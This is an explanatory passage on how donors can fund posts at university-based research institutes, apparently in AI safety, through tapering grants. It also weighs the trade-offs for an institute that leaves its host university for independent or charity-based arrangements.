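A donor can encourage a university to take over a new post by paying for it only at the start. For a post that costs $200,000 a year, the donor might pay the full cost for three years, two-thirds in the fourth and a third in the fifth. That would cost the donor $800,000, compared with $5 million for an endowment with a 4% payout. The university would pay $67,000 in the fourth year, $133,000 in the fifth and the full $200,000 from the sixth, so it would have time to find the money, perhaps from a salary freed by a retirement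 or from students' fees.

Before a donor pays for a post, the university should promise to continue it after the donation ends. Otherwise it can let the post end when the money runs out. In return, the university will usually want teaching and publications that its own academics value. The assistant professorship that CSER advertised in 2026 included teaching but was still for a fixed term.

University salaries don't make everyone at an institute less dependent on a donor. Departments rarely want to employ a research engineer permanently on an AI safety project, and may be no more willing to pay for events staff. A professor who keeps a university salary but loses the engineers, postdocs and students may have to return to cheaper research. So donor money could be most useful for jobs the university won't take over.

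### Leaving the university

An institute can also leave its host university, as FHI's governance team did. It can then hire faster, set its own salaries and accept unusual grants, but it has to pay for offices, accountants and lawyers. It also loses the ability to award the university's degrees and its supply of doctoral students. If a bankrupt donor demands money back, an independent group can't rely on a university as rich as Stanford to pay.

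Leaving a host university makes sense when the university is the main obstacle, but it usually makes an institute more dependent on donors. If the university paid four of the institute's professors $200,000 each and they all left with it, the institute would have to raise another $800,000 a year, probably from its existing donors. The extra cost would be much smaller for an institute whose staff were already paid entirely from grants and donations.

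A group could take a less drastic step, such as getting help from BERI or moving only its engineers and administrators to an outside charity while its professors and students stay at the university.

That would keep some public money available. GovSignals says only American universities and military academies can lead AI Forge projects, so an independent non-profit can't apply by itself. It could ask to join a university's team as a consultant or subcontractor, but the university would have to hold the contract.
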